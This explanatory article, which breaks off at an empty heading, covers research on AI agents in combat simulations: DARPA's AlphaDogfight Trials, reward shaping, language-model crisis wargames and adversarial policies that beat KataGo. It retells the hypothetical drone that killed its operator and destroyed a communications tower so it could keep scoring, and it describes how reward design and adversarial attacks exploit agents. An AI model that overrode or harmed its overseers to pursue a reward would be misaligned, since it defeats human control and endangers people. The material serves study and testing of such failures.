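# Studying AI Behaviour in Simulated Combat

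## What a simulated combat environment is and what researchers record in it

A simulated combat environment is software that models a fight or a crisis, takes decisions from players and computes the consequences. Armed forces have used such software for decades to train crews and test plans. More recently, military and academic researchers have put artificial intelligence (AI) systems in the players' role to see what they do before anyone relies on them. These simulations include virtual dogfights, battles on a map and crises between fictional states.

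Researchers work in simulation because real combat yields so little evidence. Wars are rare, and nobody can rerun one with a single condition changed. Trials with real weapons are expensive and can kill people. *Distributed Interactive Simulation of Combat* (1995), an Office of Technology Assessment background paper for the US Congress, gave the same reason for linking the simulators of tank and aircraft crews, which let forces practise what was too expensive or too dangerous to practise with real weapons. Armed forces also keep the performance of their radars and missiles secret, so open research relies on approximations. Sun and Tan (2026), in *BVR Sim*, acknowledge that the simplified public figures in their own simulator are approximations.

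### The observation-action loop

Researchers call an AI system in such an environment an agent. The agent repeatedly receives information about its situation and chooses actions. Sun and Tan's simulator, for example, models air combat beyond visual range, in which pilots fire long-range missiles at aircraft they can detect only with sensors.

In the scenarios that come with the software, the environment sends the agent an observation every 0.4 seconds of simulated time. The observation is a table with a row for each aircraft or missile and 40 numbers in each row, covering position, speed, orientation, side, weapons and threat. The agent then picks one of 15 changes of heading (at most 45 degrees), one of 15 changes of altitude (at most 80 metres) and one of 9 changes of speed (at most 80 metres per second), and either fires or holds fire, which makes 4,050 possible actions at each step. A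 conventional flight controller, tuned to the type of aircraft, turns the command into movements of the control surfaces. If the agent fires, the simulator picks the target and the missile.

Then the simulator computes the result. The *2019 Tutorial Combat Modeling* summarizes the content of combat models in four verbs, "move, shoot, look, and communicate", and Sun and Tan's software mainly simulates the first three. It advances the flight physics in steps of 0.02 seconds or less, flies the missiles and updates what each aircraft has detected. It then sends out a new observation, and the cycle repeats until the fight is decided or time runs out. The software can log the flight paths for replay, along with the winner and a breakdown of the score. On a desktop computer, a fight between two aircraft runs about 104 times faster than real time, so five minutes of combat take roughly three seconds.

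A crisis game runs on the same loop, with text in place of physics. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes Snow Globe, an early system of this kind built around language models, which are AI systems trained on text that answer written prompts. Each player receives the history of the game so far, a description of the character it is to play, and the question "What action or actions do you take in response?" Another language-model agent acts as referee. It decides what each move achieves, which wargamers call adjudication, and writes an account of the combined outcome. To get developments that no player had planned, such as riots or terrorism, Hogan and Brennen added the instruction "Include unexpected consequences" to the referee's prompt.

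One run proves little because chance affects both kinds of game, so researchers repeat the run many times, then change one thing and repeat it again. Hogan and Brennen did this with two invented countries, Azuristan and Crimsonia, that both want the same province. When they told both leaders to avoid war at all costs, armed conflict broke out in 1 of 20 runs. With a hawk in charge of Crimsonia it broke out in 4 of 20, and with hawks on both sides in 14 of 20. Luck could easily explain the rise from 1 to 4, but hardly the rise from 4 to 14. However, they had instructed the hawks to pursue their goals even if that meant starting a war, so the experiment mostly shows that the models act on the character they are given. Hogan and Brennen also warn against trusting the raw probabilities.

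Researchers can change things other than the player. In *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*, Search (2025) spent a week varying the training method, the observations and the threats around a simulated F-16.

### Trained agents and prompted language models

Two different kinds of AI system go through this loop. One kind learns to fight inside the simulator through reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training that makes actions more likely when they lead to higher reward. Gorton, Strand and Brathen (2024), in *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning*, describe the goal as a policy (a rule for turning observations into actions) that earns the most total reward over time, with later rewards usually counting somewhat less. In current work, the policy is usually a neural network.

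The reward is a number, and a designer decides what earns it. In Sun and Tan's simulator it is a weighted sum of terms for closing on the enemy, gaining height, launching and evading missiles, surviving and winning. An agent rewarded only for winning would often take a long time to win by chance, so most designers add intermediate rewards for behaviour they think useful, a practice known as reward shaping. A trained agent's habits therefore depend partly on the designer's choice of rewards, as well as on the combat itself.

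A general language model is already trained, mostly on material unrelated to war. The researcher writes a prompt that assigns it the role of a president or a commander and reads its response. Hogan and Brennen gave their models no training for any particular game and no examples of good play.

The records differ accordingly. For a trained agent, researchers record trajectories (the sequence of observations, actions and rewards in each run), win rates, and curves of reward over the course of training. These records don't include the agent's reasons, so researchers have to infer them. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent with three specialised policies and a fourth that switches between them. The researchers counted how often the agent used each specialised policy against different opponents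 and inferred its style from those counts.

When a language model takes part in a simulation, researchers can record its written reasoning as well as its choices. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models lead rival powers through nuclear crises. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Over 329 turns, the models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning. Readers can compare what a model announced with what it did, which they cannot do with a flight log. It is harder to establish whether the written reasons informed a choice or merely accompanied it, and Payne treats this as a question to investigate.

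### Engagements, battles and crises

The games also come at three levels. One is the single engagement, in which a few aircraft or vehicles fight each other for seconds or minutes. Pope and colleagues' agent chose an action 50 times per simulated second in fights of up to 300 seconds.

A battle involves many units on a map, and the important choices are where they go and what they attack. *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach* (Black and Darken, 2025) uses Atlatl, a deliberately simple battle simulator from the US Naval Postgraduate School, with a board of hexagons. Each unit starts with 100 strength points and leaves the game when it falls below 50. A side scores for the damage it does and for the cities it holds. A lone city is worth 24 points per phase, with two phases per turn. These scores set how many losses a city is worth, and an agent trained on them will trade units for cities at that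 rate.

In a political crisis game, the players are governments, and most of their moves are non-military. One decision in the Azuristan game covered a year. Crisis games also differ in how much freedom players have. Hogan and Brennen distinguish quantitative wargames, in which players choose from a fixed set of moves and the rules determine the consequences, from qualitative ones, in which players may propose anything possible in real life. Payne's models picked from a ladder of 30 options, while the leaders of Azuristan and Crimsonia could write whatever they liked.

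Results at one level do not automatically apply to another. An agent that wins dogfights has never had to decide whether to start a war, and a model that bluffs well in a crisis may be very bad at moving tanks.

### Live, virtual and constructive simulation

Militaries use an older classification of simulations, based on whether the people and systems involved are real. The US Department of Defense (DoD) sets it out in its 2011 modelling and simulation glossary. In live simulation, real people operate real systems, as in a field exercise. It counts as simulation because nobody faces a live enemy. In virtual simulation, real people operate simulated systems, as when a pilot uses a cockpit simulator. In constructive simulation, simulated people operate simulated systems. Real people may give orders to the simulation but do not determine the outcome.

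Most of the AI studies are constructive. When a human pilot in a simulator fights an AI opponent, the exercise is virtual for the pilot and constructive for the AI. HandWiki's *Live, Virtual, and Constructive* (2022) points out that the scheme has no category for simulated people working real equipment, which is where an AI system flying a real fighter would belong.

These exercises used simulated people long before the current wave of AI. The military calls them computer-generated forces, which are simulated units that act partly or wholly on their own and stand in for friends, enemies and neutrals whom no human is playing. For most of their history, programmers have scripted them by interviewing experts, modelling what a competent pilot or commander would do and writing the model out as rules. Black and Darken's scripted agent is a typical example. It compares the strength of the two sides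 to choose an offensive or defensive posture. A unit with enemies in range then attacks one of them at random, and any other unit moves to the hexagon with the best score for its posture.

Scripted forces are reliable and easy to understand, but they are also predictable. According to Gorton and colleagues, instructors must control many of their actions by hand to give pilots the practice they need. This is one reason for the shift to learning agents. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) describes that shift as a move from simple scripts to systems that work out strategies over millions of simulated games. Scripts are still used as practice opponents and as the baseline that a learned agent has to beat.

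### Four purposes

People build these environments for at least four purposes, and a good result for one can be worthless for another.

The oldest purpose of simulated combat is training people, and for this an AI agent's resemblance to a person matters more than almost anything else. *The training force of the future*, from the Australian Department of Defence, reports an experiment in which AI agents played human operators in exercises for air battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft from a control room. It reports that participants could not tell the agents from human role players, but the department published no figures.

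Researchers also use simulators to develop tactics. For this use it hardly matters whether a human would ever have flown the same way, and an inhuman idea may be the most valuable kind. Scukins, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *BVR Gym*, built their simulator because expert pilots can spend many hours developing new manoeuvres, and a small change in equipment may change which manoeuvres work best. Chance, Pender and colleagues, in *Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool*, trained agents to play the enemy ("Red") so that planners could see what a clever opponent might try. In one air scenario Red reached a 91% chance of winning against a superior force. This result is a finding about the plan under test and does not certify the agent for any use, and the simulator's aircraft and weapons were generic and did not represent real ones.

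A third purpose is to test a particular AI system that someone may one day field. The AlphaDogfight Trials, a simulated dogfighting contest run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, are an example because they were a step towards AI control of full-scale aircraft. For this purpose, researchers need to know how the version being tested performs across the conditions it will meet. Similarly, when the DoD accredits a simulation, it officially certifies it as fit for a specific purpose.

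Payne's study serves the fourth purpose, learning how AI systems behave in general. He argues that earlier writers had to theorise about how such systems would reason under nuclear pressure because they had no data on actual AI decisions. The agent is studied as an example of AI systems, so its behaviour in the game is of interest even if no ministry plans to let a language model command missiles. However, a claim about AI in general needs evidence from more than one model and one scenario.

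### Fidelity, transfer and construct validity

How far any such result reaches into the real world depends on three properties, which are easy to run together.

Fidelity is how closely a simulation matches the part of the world it represents. It can be high in one respect and low in another. The AlphaDogfight simulator used a detailed aerodynamic model of the F-16, which Pope and colleagues rightly count in its favour. But its sensing was unrealistic, because it gave each agent the opponent's position, speed, orientation and remaining health with no sensor error.

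Transfer is whether behaviour from one setting persists in another. Sun and Tan trained a policy only on a simulated F-16 and then tested it in a simulated F-22, with 960 fights in each condition. The policy won 80% of them with a flight controller tuned to the F-22 and none with the F-16's controller settings, so its success depended heavily on the controller, which was not trained. The policy had won only 53% of its fights in the F-16, but a simple rule-based pilot also did better in the F-22, which suggests that part of the gain came from the aircraft. Sun and Tan could recover only summary figures from this older experiment, and all of it took place inside one simulator.

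Construct validity is whether a test measures the property it is said to measure. In the AlphaDogfight Trials, agents fired no shots. Instead, an aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a cone two degrees wide in front of its nose. At a distance of *d* feet, the damage per second was (3,000 − *d*) / 2,500, which falls from 1 at 500 feet to 0 at 3,000 feet. An agent could also win because its opponent dropped below an altitude of 1,000 feet. A win therefore measured the ability to point at another aircraft at close range and stay out of its cone, or sometimes just the ability to stay above the altitude limit. These skills are part of dogfighting, but the test left out gunnery, and more accurate aerodynamics would not fix that.

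The DoD glossary also describes a looser check, face validation, in which people who know the real system judge whether a simulation's inputs and outputs look realistic. A fighter pilot could find every turn in these duels convincing even though the score counts aim rather than hits.

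## Agents trained in combat simulators and the tactics they develop

The AlphaDogfight Trials gave eight teams less than a year to build an agent that could win duels under these rules. DARPA began the contest in September 2019 as a low-risk first step in its Air Combat Evolution programme, which aims to let AI systems handle close combat while a human pilot manages the wider battle. The contest is unusually well documented because the organisers and one finalist published accounts of what they built and what it did.

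### The AlphaDogfight Trials

The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the arena and ran the events. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White et al., 2022) describes how APL took an F-16 model from JSBSim, an open-source flight simulator, and added software that sent information to the teams' agents and relayed the agents' control commands to the aircraft.

APL also supplied practice opponents of increasing difficulty. The easiest, Zombie, flew straight and level at a fixed speed, much like a cruise missile. Rosie, the next one up, made small changes of height and speed on a timer. Bud ranked above Rosie and had scripted responses to a handful of situations it could recognise. Such an agent might brake hard when an enemy closed in from behind, so that the enemy shot past. AlphaMav0, the most difficult, had learned to fight by playing against copies of itself, with no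 human input.

The teams ranged from major defence contractors to a four-person firm, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). At the first trial, in November 2019, their agents struggled to fly. In Aviation Week's *DARPA*, a report on the final, the lead developer at Heron Systems, a small company, says that in the earlier trials its agents broke the altitude limit almost half the time when they were on the defensive. By the second trial, in January 2020, pilots thought the agents' flying resembled the basic manoeuvres that pilots themselves learn.

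The final event took three days in August 2020. The teams fought APL's agents on the first day and each other on the second. The best four then entered a knockout, with 20 duels in each match. Lockheed Martin beat PhysicsAI by 13 kills to 2, and Heron beat Aurora Flight Sciences by 17 to 2. Heron then beat Lockheed Martin by 16 to 4 in the final. Lockheed Martin has since adopted the contest format for its own AI Fight Club.

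Heron's agent, Falco, then fought an F-16 pilot, call sign Banger, who had more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft and had graduated from the Air Force's weapons instructor course. Falco won all five duels. Banger never fired a shot, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*.

Five duels against one pilot are a small sample. An agent with a 55% chance of winning each duel would win all five about once in 20 attempts. But Pope and colleagues, who built Lockheed Martin's agent, report that theirs also beat a graduate of the instructor course 5–0. The organisers' accounts mention only Heron's match. Together, the two results make luck an unlikely explanation. How the agents won goes back to how they trained.

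### Self-play and Elo ratings

An agent that practises against a fixed opponent has little left to learn once it can beat that opponent every time. Self-play avoids this by training the agent against copies of itself, so that its opponents improve as it does. But an agent that trains only against its latest copy may forget how to beat older styles. It may also find a counter to its last tactic, then a counter to that counter, and eventually return to the tactic it started with.

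APL's solution was to keep a pool of past agents for the newest agent to fight. The software checks the newest agent's win rate at intervals and, when it is high enough, adds a frozen copy to the pool and continues training the next version. The software draws stronger opponents more often than weaker ones, but the weaker ones stay in the pool. DeMay and colleagues say the agent needs this variety to avoid specialising in beating one opponent.

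The two finalists did something similar on a larger scale. Lockheed Martin's agent began against easy scripted opponents. Once it was winning more often than losing, the team added earlier versions of the agent, its component policies on their own, and imitations of rival teams' agents, for a total of thirty opponents plus self-play. The software then favoured the opponents that were giving the agent trouble, but kept each opponent's share of the fights between 0.2% and 11.7%.

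Heron trained Falco for about five weeks against a league of 102 agents with different rewards, network designs and ways of controlling the aircraft. Aviation Week credits Falco with billions of dogfights and the equivalent of 30 years' flying, but these figures are inconsistent. Thirty years is about 950 million seconds, so even one billion dogfights would have averaged less than a second each. Heron's claim of at least 4 billion "training examples" makes more sense as a count of individual decisions, which would amount to nearly 13 years of flying at Falco's rate of ten decisions a second.

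To choose opponents of the right strength, the software needs a measure of skill. APL used Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo devised for chess players. In the usual version, the expected score of player A against player B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings, and a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. After a game with actual score S, player A's new rating is R_A + K(S − E), where K is a constant that sets how fast ratings move.

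If an agent rated 1,600 meets one rated 1,400, the exponent is −200/400, or −0.5, and the stronger agent's expected score is 1 / (1 + 0.316), or about 0.76. With K set at 32, the stronger agent gains about 8 points if it wins and loses about 24, three times as many, if it loses.

Used in reverse, the formula converts Heron's 16–4 win in the final into a rating gap of about 240 points. But 20 duels is a small sample, and if each duel counts as an independent trial, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere between about 60 and 420 points. Pope and colleagues also found that the same network gave slightly different outputs on different graphics chips. The differences were around one part in a million, but they compounded 50 times a second and sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team rounded the network's inputs and outputs to remove the effect.

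An Elo rating reduces an agent's skill to one number, which works poorly when results depend on fighting style. Lockheed Martin's component policies had no clear ranking. The aggressive one did better when it started with an advantage, and the one that fought for position did better from an even start. Three agents that beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, would all get the same rating. A rating also reflects only the opponents an agent has met, so an opponent trained to exploit a highly rated agent may still find a weakness.

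### The head-on gun attack

Falco won most of its duels by turning straight towards its opponent, firing as the two aircraft closed nose to nose and veering away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. DeMay and colleagues call these accurate forward gun attacks key to its success. Falco scored most of its kills against Banger at or soon after the merge, when the two aircraft pass each other.

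Human pilots do not practise nose-to-nose gun attacks because training rules forbid them. The U.S. Air Force's *AFI11-214* (2020), its instruction on air combat training, normally requires aircraft to stay at least 500 feet apart. It also requires an attacker to stop any gun attack from more than 135 degrees of aspect inside 9,000 feet. Aspect is the angle from the target's tail, so 180 degrees is nose to nose. Since the gun in the trials reached only 3,000 feet, every nose-to-nose hit would have broken this rule. Colonel Dan Javorsek, who ran the programme for DARPA, said that both aircraft, including Banger's, routinely broke the limits.

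Pilots evidently know about the attack in Falco's game plan, because the Air Force's training rules specifically ban it. The Center for Public Integrity therefore goes too far in calling the plan "unimaginable for human pilots". The ban is meant to prevent collisions in training, but pilots also have a reason to avoid the attack in war, because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the wreckage. The trials added evidence that the attack works extremely well for a pilot that can aim precisely enough and has nothing to fear from a near miss.

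In DARPA's simulated dogfight, the damage cone was narrow, with a margin of about 17 feet to either side at 1,000 feet. But the agents received the opponent's exact position, while Banger, the human pilot, had to judge it through a virtual-reality headset. An F-35 instructor told Sandboxx News (*AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight*) that the hardest part of dogfighting is perceiving what the adversary is doing, and the agents never had to do this.

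The simulator also gave Banger some advantages. An icon pointed towards the enemy when it was out of view, the display flashed red when he was under fire, and he could turn at nine times the force of gravity without feeling it.

Pope and colleagues mention no penalty for colliding or flying through debris. Heron's lead developer, Ben Bell, told Sandboxx News that Falco gave equal weight to damaging its opponent and to its own safety, and that it would take a head-on pass if it estimated a 51% chance of a kill.

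Falco's choice depends on that equal weighting. Assume that every pass ends with one aircraft destroyed, that a kill earns 1 point and that being shot down loses *w* points. The pass is then worth taking when the chance of a kill is above *w* / (1 + *w*). If *w* is 1, the threshold is 50%, and Falco's choice is correct. If *w* is 9, the threshold rises to 90%. An air force would have good reason to prefer the higher threshold, since an aircraft that kept accepting 51% odds would survive ten passes about once in 840 attempts. Bell said that Heron could adjust the agent to put its own safety first.

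Banger, however, said he would love to have an autonomous aircraft take that shot for him in real combat. He also thought the training rules had put him at a disadvantage by building habits Falco could exploit.

Verdict reports that after four defeats, Banger told the organisers that the standard things fighter pilots do were not working. In the fifth duel he turned hard away and took the fight down towards the altitude limit, where earlier versions of Heron's agents had often crashed. The plan was sensible and he lasted longer, but Heron had trained its agents out of that weakness in the months before the final. The agents could not learn during the event, so only Banger was adapting, and he had five duels to do it.

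### How reward shaping produces tactics

Lockheed Martin's agent also attacked head-on, and its published reward functions show why. The environment rewarded only damage, which an untrained agent almost never inflicts, so Pope and colleagues added other rewards with advice from fighter pilots. After former military flyers watched replays, the team adjusted these rewards until the behaviour looked right.

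The three specialised policies differed mainly in their rewards. One was rewarded for staying behind the opponent with its nose pointed at the opponent's tail, a position pilots call the control zone. For the other two, the shooters, the team replaced this term with a simple penalty for pointing away from the opponent. The penalty did not depend on which side they attacked from, so the shooters learned to attack from every side, including head-on.

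A smaller change separated the two shooters. For the aggressive one, a hit had a weight of 2 at 2,900 feet, rising to 4 at 1,000 feet, while for the conservative one it had a weight of 3 at any distance. The aggressive shooter went for close, damaging shots that left it open to a counterattack, and the conservative shooter tried to hold a position from which it could keep scoring.

Some evidence suggests that the extra rewards made the agent better at winning. Several versions of the policy that switched between the three specialists each fought 300 test duels. One version gained points only for hits and lost points only for being hit, and it won 91 more duels than it lost. The next two also lost points for facing away from the opponent and for flying too low, and they won 119 and 126 more duels than they lost. The team changed the mix of starting positions at the same time, so the rewards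 may not account for the whole improvement.

Extra rewards can also teach an agent the wrong behaviour. Suppose an agent earns 0.5 points for every second it stays behind the enemy, and 100 points for a kill, which ends the fight. If it spends 60 seconds behind the enemy and then shoots it down, it earns 30 + 100 = 130 points. If it follows the enemy for the full 300 seconds without firing, it earns 150. The agent will learn not to shoot, or at least not early, even though the designer added the 0.5 points only to help it get into a position to shoot.

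The highest-scoring plan under these rewards is to follow the enemy for almost all of the 300 seconds and then shoot it down, which earns nearly 250 points. An agent that has learned to follow without firing may never discover this plan. Most commanders would not want it to, because the plan leaves an enemy fighter in the air for nearly five minutes for no military reason.

To keep the agent from delaying its shot, the designer can award points once for reaching the position and deduct them if the agent loses it, so that waiting earns nothing. Another option is to make later rewards count for less. Lockheed Martin's policies discounted each step by 1%, which at 50 steps a second cuts the value of a reward by about 40% for every second of delay. At that rate, following the enemy indefinitely would be worth little more than one point, and the agent would shoot as soon as it could. But such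 a steep discount also leaves the agent with little reason to prepare for anything more than a few seconds away.

Lockheed Martin's agent had a related problem in the final. Training fights often ended almost as soon as one side scored a hit, so the agent had few examples of shooting to learn from. The team gave both aircraft ten times their normal health to make the fights last longer. The agent also had no information about its opponent's health, so it could not tell when a fight was nearly won.

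Against Falco, the agent scored 7% more shots but did less damage per shot because it fired from further away. It appeared to break off its attack inside 800 feet to prepare for the next exchange. Most of the duels ended there, because Falco kept firing and survived with a little health left. Pope and colleagues suspect that they had accidentally trained the agent to give away near victories. They did not retrain it with normal health to check, but under the scoring rule, breaking off early gave up a lot of damage. Damage rises as distance falls, so in a head-on pass at constant speed and with perfect aim, about 23% of the total comes between 800 and 500 feet.

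Heron had a different but compatible explanation for its success. Falco issued ten commands a second, while many rivals seemed to issue 50. Bell believed that the lower rate made Falco's flying smoother and kept its nose on target in the fractions of a second when Lockheed Martin's agent had drifted off.

DeMay and colleagues warn that reward shaping often encourages unintended behaviour and can keep an agent from finding the best solution, because the designer has already specified part of it. They prefer curriculum learning, in which the agent starts with an easy version of the task and moves on to harder ones as it improves. A good curriculum can make extra rewards unnecessary, but someone still has to design the steps.

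### The drone that did not attack its operator

The best-known story about a badly designed reward in a military simulation describes events that never happened. At a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying air-defence missiles. In his account, when the drone's human operator refused permission to strike, the drone killed the operator because the refusals kept it from earning points. After the trainers penalised it for this, it destroyed the communications tower that the operator used to send the refusals.

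News outlets around the world reported this as a real test. Hamilton then told the Society that he had misspoken. He said that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation. The Air Force also denied running one. Hamilton maintained that the outcome was plausible.

The logic is the same as in the invented dogfight, since an agent rewarded only for destroying missiles loses points whenever someone stops it. But an agent can learn this behaviour only in a simulator that lets it attack the operator and the tower, and that ends the refusals once they are gone. The agent would also have to discover the attack by chance during training. Whether that would happen depends on details that the thought experiment leaves out, so the story illustrates the danger but provides no evidence of how often trained agents behave this way.

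### Platforms for discovering behaviour

Since the trials, DARPA's programme has moved to real aircraft, including the X-62A, a modified F-16. Other researchers have built simulators to find new tactics or train agents more efficiently. These simulators vary widely in how much they reveal about the agents' behaviour.

Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group built a combat simulator called ACE0. It is deliberately simple, so researchers can learn it in a day or two, whereas a full military simulator typically requires a two-week course. In *Multi-Agent Simulation for AI Behaviour Discovery in Operations Research*, Papasimeon and Benke (2021) use the term "behaviour discovery" for methods that search for tactics experts might not have considered. They argue that these methods are needed because experts can describe only how people use existing equipment, and air forces will probably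 fly autonomous aircraft differently.

The test problem is to get behind another aircraft and stay there, and the platform offers three ways to score this. The first gives 1 point if the pursuer is in the rear half of the space around the target and has the target in front of it. The second gives partial credit that rises as the angles and distance approach the ideal. The third gives 1 point only if the pursuer is within 60 degrees of the target's tail, points its nose within 30 degrees of the target, is within weapon range and is flying at nearly the same speed.

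The choice of score matters because an agent trained on the first one could stop improving in a position from which it could not shoot at anything. A pursuer that is 80 degrees off the target's tail, with its nose 80 degrees off the target, gets the maximum on the first score. At the ideal distance it gets 0.56 on the second, and it gets zero on the third.

Academic partners tried several methods on this problem. One group used evolutionary algorithms, which make random changes to a set of candidate tactics and keep the best. They began by tuning the numbers in a handwritten tactic, then let the algorithm decide when to switch between manoeuvres, and next had it build tactics from basic flight commands. In the last two stages they evolved behaviour trees, which arrange conditions and manoeuvres in a branching structure. Finding a workable scoring function was a main difficulty throughout.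 Papasimeon and Benke report no win rates, describe no new tactic, and leave open how to measure whether a discovered tactic is new or robust. Their paper therefore supports using the platform to search for tactics, but does not show that such a search finds useful ones.

Sun and Tan released their simulator in August 2026 with win rates for the policy they trained only on the F-16 and for another they trained on five types of aircraft. The second policy's average win rate across the five types was 55%, against 47% for the F-16 specialist. More surprisingly, it also did better in the F-16, with 66% against 53%. Training on varied aircraft may have taught it something more general about fighting, but these figures come from the same incomplete records as the F-22 result, and repeating the training may not reproduce them.

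Sun and Tan also trained pairs of aircraft to fight other pairs, using two different learning methods. Rewards rose with both methods over about 22.5 million steps, but they ran each method only once and say that the reward curves are not evidence of learned coordination. The pairs may have learned to work together, or each aircraft may have become a better fighter on its own, and neither the curves nor a win rate would show which.

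Of these studies, only the accounts of the AlphaDogfight Trials describe tactics in any detail, because people watched the fights. Others could describe tactics by watching replays from Sun and Tan's software, but agents using its standard controls can't invent new ways to divide targets among a team, because the simulator picks the targets.

### EURISKO and the effect of changing the rules

An earlier case shows what happens to a discovered tactic when the rules change. In 1981 Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, entered a tournament based on the science-fiction game Traveller. Each player had a trillion credits to design a fleet of warships under a long set of rules, and the fleets then fought each other.

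Lenat gave the rules to EURISKO, a program that proposed designs, tested them in simulated battles and kept what worked. Unlike a reinforcement learner, it used written rules of thumb, which it could also revise. Lenat reviewed the results and steered the search. He later credited the victory about 60% to himself and 40% to the program.

The fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Experienced players thought it looked absurd, but it won the tournament. For 1982 the organisers changed the rules to make a fleet's agility matter more. Lenat ran the program again, and the new fleet also won, destroying its own damaged ships so that they would not slow down the rest. The organisers then told Lenat they would stop holding the tournament if he entered and won again, so he retired.

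Both fleets exploited features of a particular rulebook, and their success showed little about how to build a navy. Falco's head-on attack likewise worked under rules that gave the agent perfect information and imposed no penalty for near misses. Researchers could test how far the tactic depends on those rules by changing them, as the Traveller organisers changed theirs. They could add sensor errors and a penalty for passing within 500 feet, retrain the agent, and see whether it still flies straight at its opponent.

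## Whether simulated behaviour holds against new opponents and in real aircraft

Even if the rules stay the same, a learned tactic can fail when the agent meets an opponent unlike any it trained against, or when it moves from the simulator to an aircraft that handles a little differently. The best evidence on unfamiliar opponents comes from the board game Go. Most of the evidence on real aircraft comes from the X-62A, the modified F-16 that DARPA's programme uses at Edwards Air Force Base in California.

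### Why a high rating can hide a fatal weakness

Suppose agent A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A. If they fight each other equally often, their Elo ratings will be equal. Equal ratings imply an even contest between any two of them, which is wrong for every pair. A commander who picks A because no agent has a higher rating will lose every fight against an enemy who sends C.

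Even a much higher rating would not guarantee that an agent beats a particular opponent. Suppose agent A fights 100 opponents equally often, all with the same fixed rating, and always beats 99 of them but always loses to the other, C. A wins 99% of its fights, which puts it about 800 points above them, roughly the gap between a chess grandmaster and a decent club player. But the 99% is an average over opponents, and in war the enemy decides which opponent A meets and has every reason to send C.

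Game theorists call this kind of weakness exploitability, and measure it as how much better the best possible opponent would do against the agent than against perfect play. In a game that perfect players would split evenly, if an opponent beats the agent 97% of the time, the agent's exploitability is at least 47 percentage points. Nobody can calculate the exact figure for a game as large as Go, so researchers train opponents and report the agent's worst result, though a more thorough search may find a worse one.

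There were decent reasons to expect very strong agents to be free of such weaknesses. An idealised version of self-play provably leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, and some researchers had argued that circles like the one above become rarer as players improve.

### The attacks on KataGo

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this expectation on KataGo, the strongest Go program then available to the public. KataGo learned by self-play and is far stronger than any human. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them.

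Wang and colleagues froze a copy of KataGo and trained a second program, an adversary, solely to beat it. Researchers call the strategy such a program learns an adversarial policy. The adversary could query KataGo's network about any position, which let it predict KataGo's replies when it looked ahead, but it had no access to the network's internal values. Because the adversary started untrained, it first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

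A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first adversary got KataGo to pass too soon, while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without look-ahead, and was trained with 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a fixed rule to KataGo against passing early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version.

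A new adversary trained against the protected version of KataGo exploited a more serious flaw. The adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before the capture.

Looking further ahead reduces the problem but does not remove it. When KataGo examined about 4,000 positions before each move, which makes it much stronger than the best humans, the adversary won 97% of 1,000 games. The adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

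The adversary is otherwise a bad Go player. It beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but even amateurs beat the adversary, so the circle exists even at the highest level of play. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the ring attack from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. The attack worked even when the researcher gave the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

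### Three defences and the attacks that broke them

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original adversary won none of 50 games against a version of KataGo from May 2023. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of 400 games with a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo that had gone through more than twice as much of this retraining. They also tried two defences of their own. The first alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The second was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the flaw came from KataGo's network design. They then trained new attackers against each.

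| Defended program | Attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, the adversary sets up a position where KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture under the rules. The attacks in the other five rows are versions of the ring, which a human can easily avoid after being shown it once.

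The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of its games against the nine-round program won only 4% when that program examined 4,096 positions per move. A different attacker, with more training, won 42% at the highest setting. Even that attacker used only 26% as much computing as the program it beat, and the gift attacker used 6%. The nine-round program had learned to beat nearly every earlier attacker, but it had not learned to handle rings in general.

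Two different types of network had the same flaw, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play caused it. An agent that trains only against copies of itself faces opponents with the same weaknesses, so it is never penalised for them.

### What carries over from Go to combat

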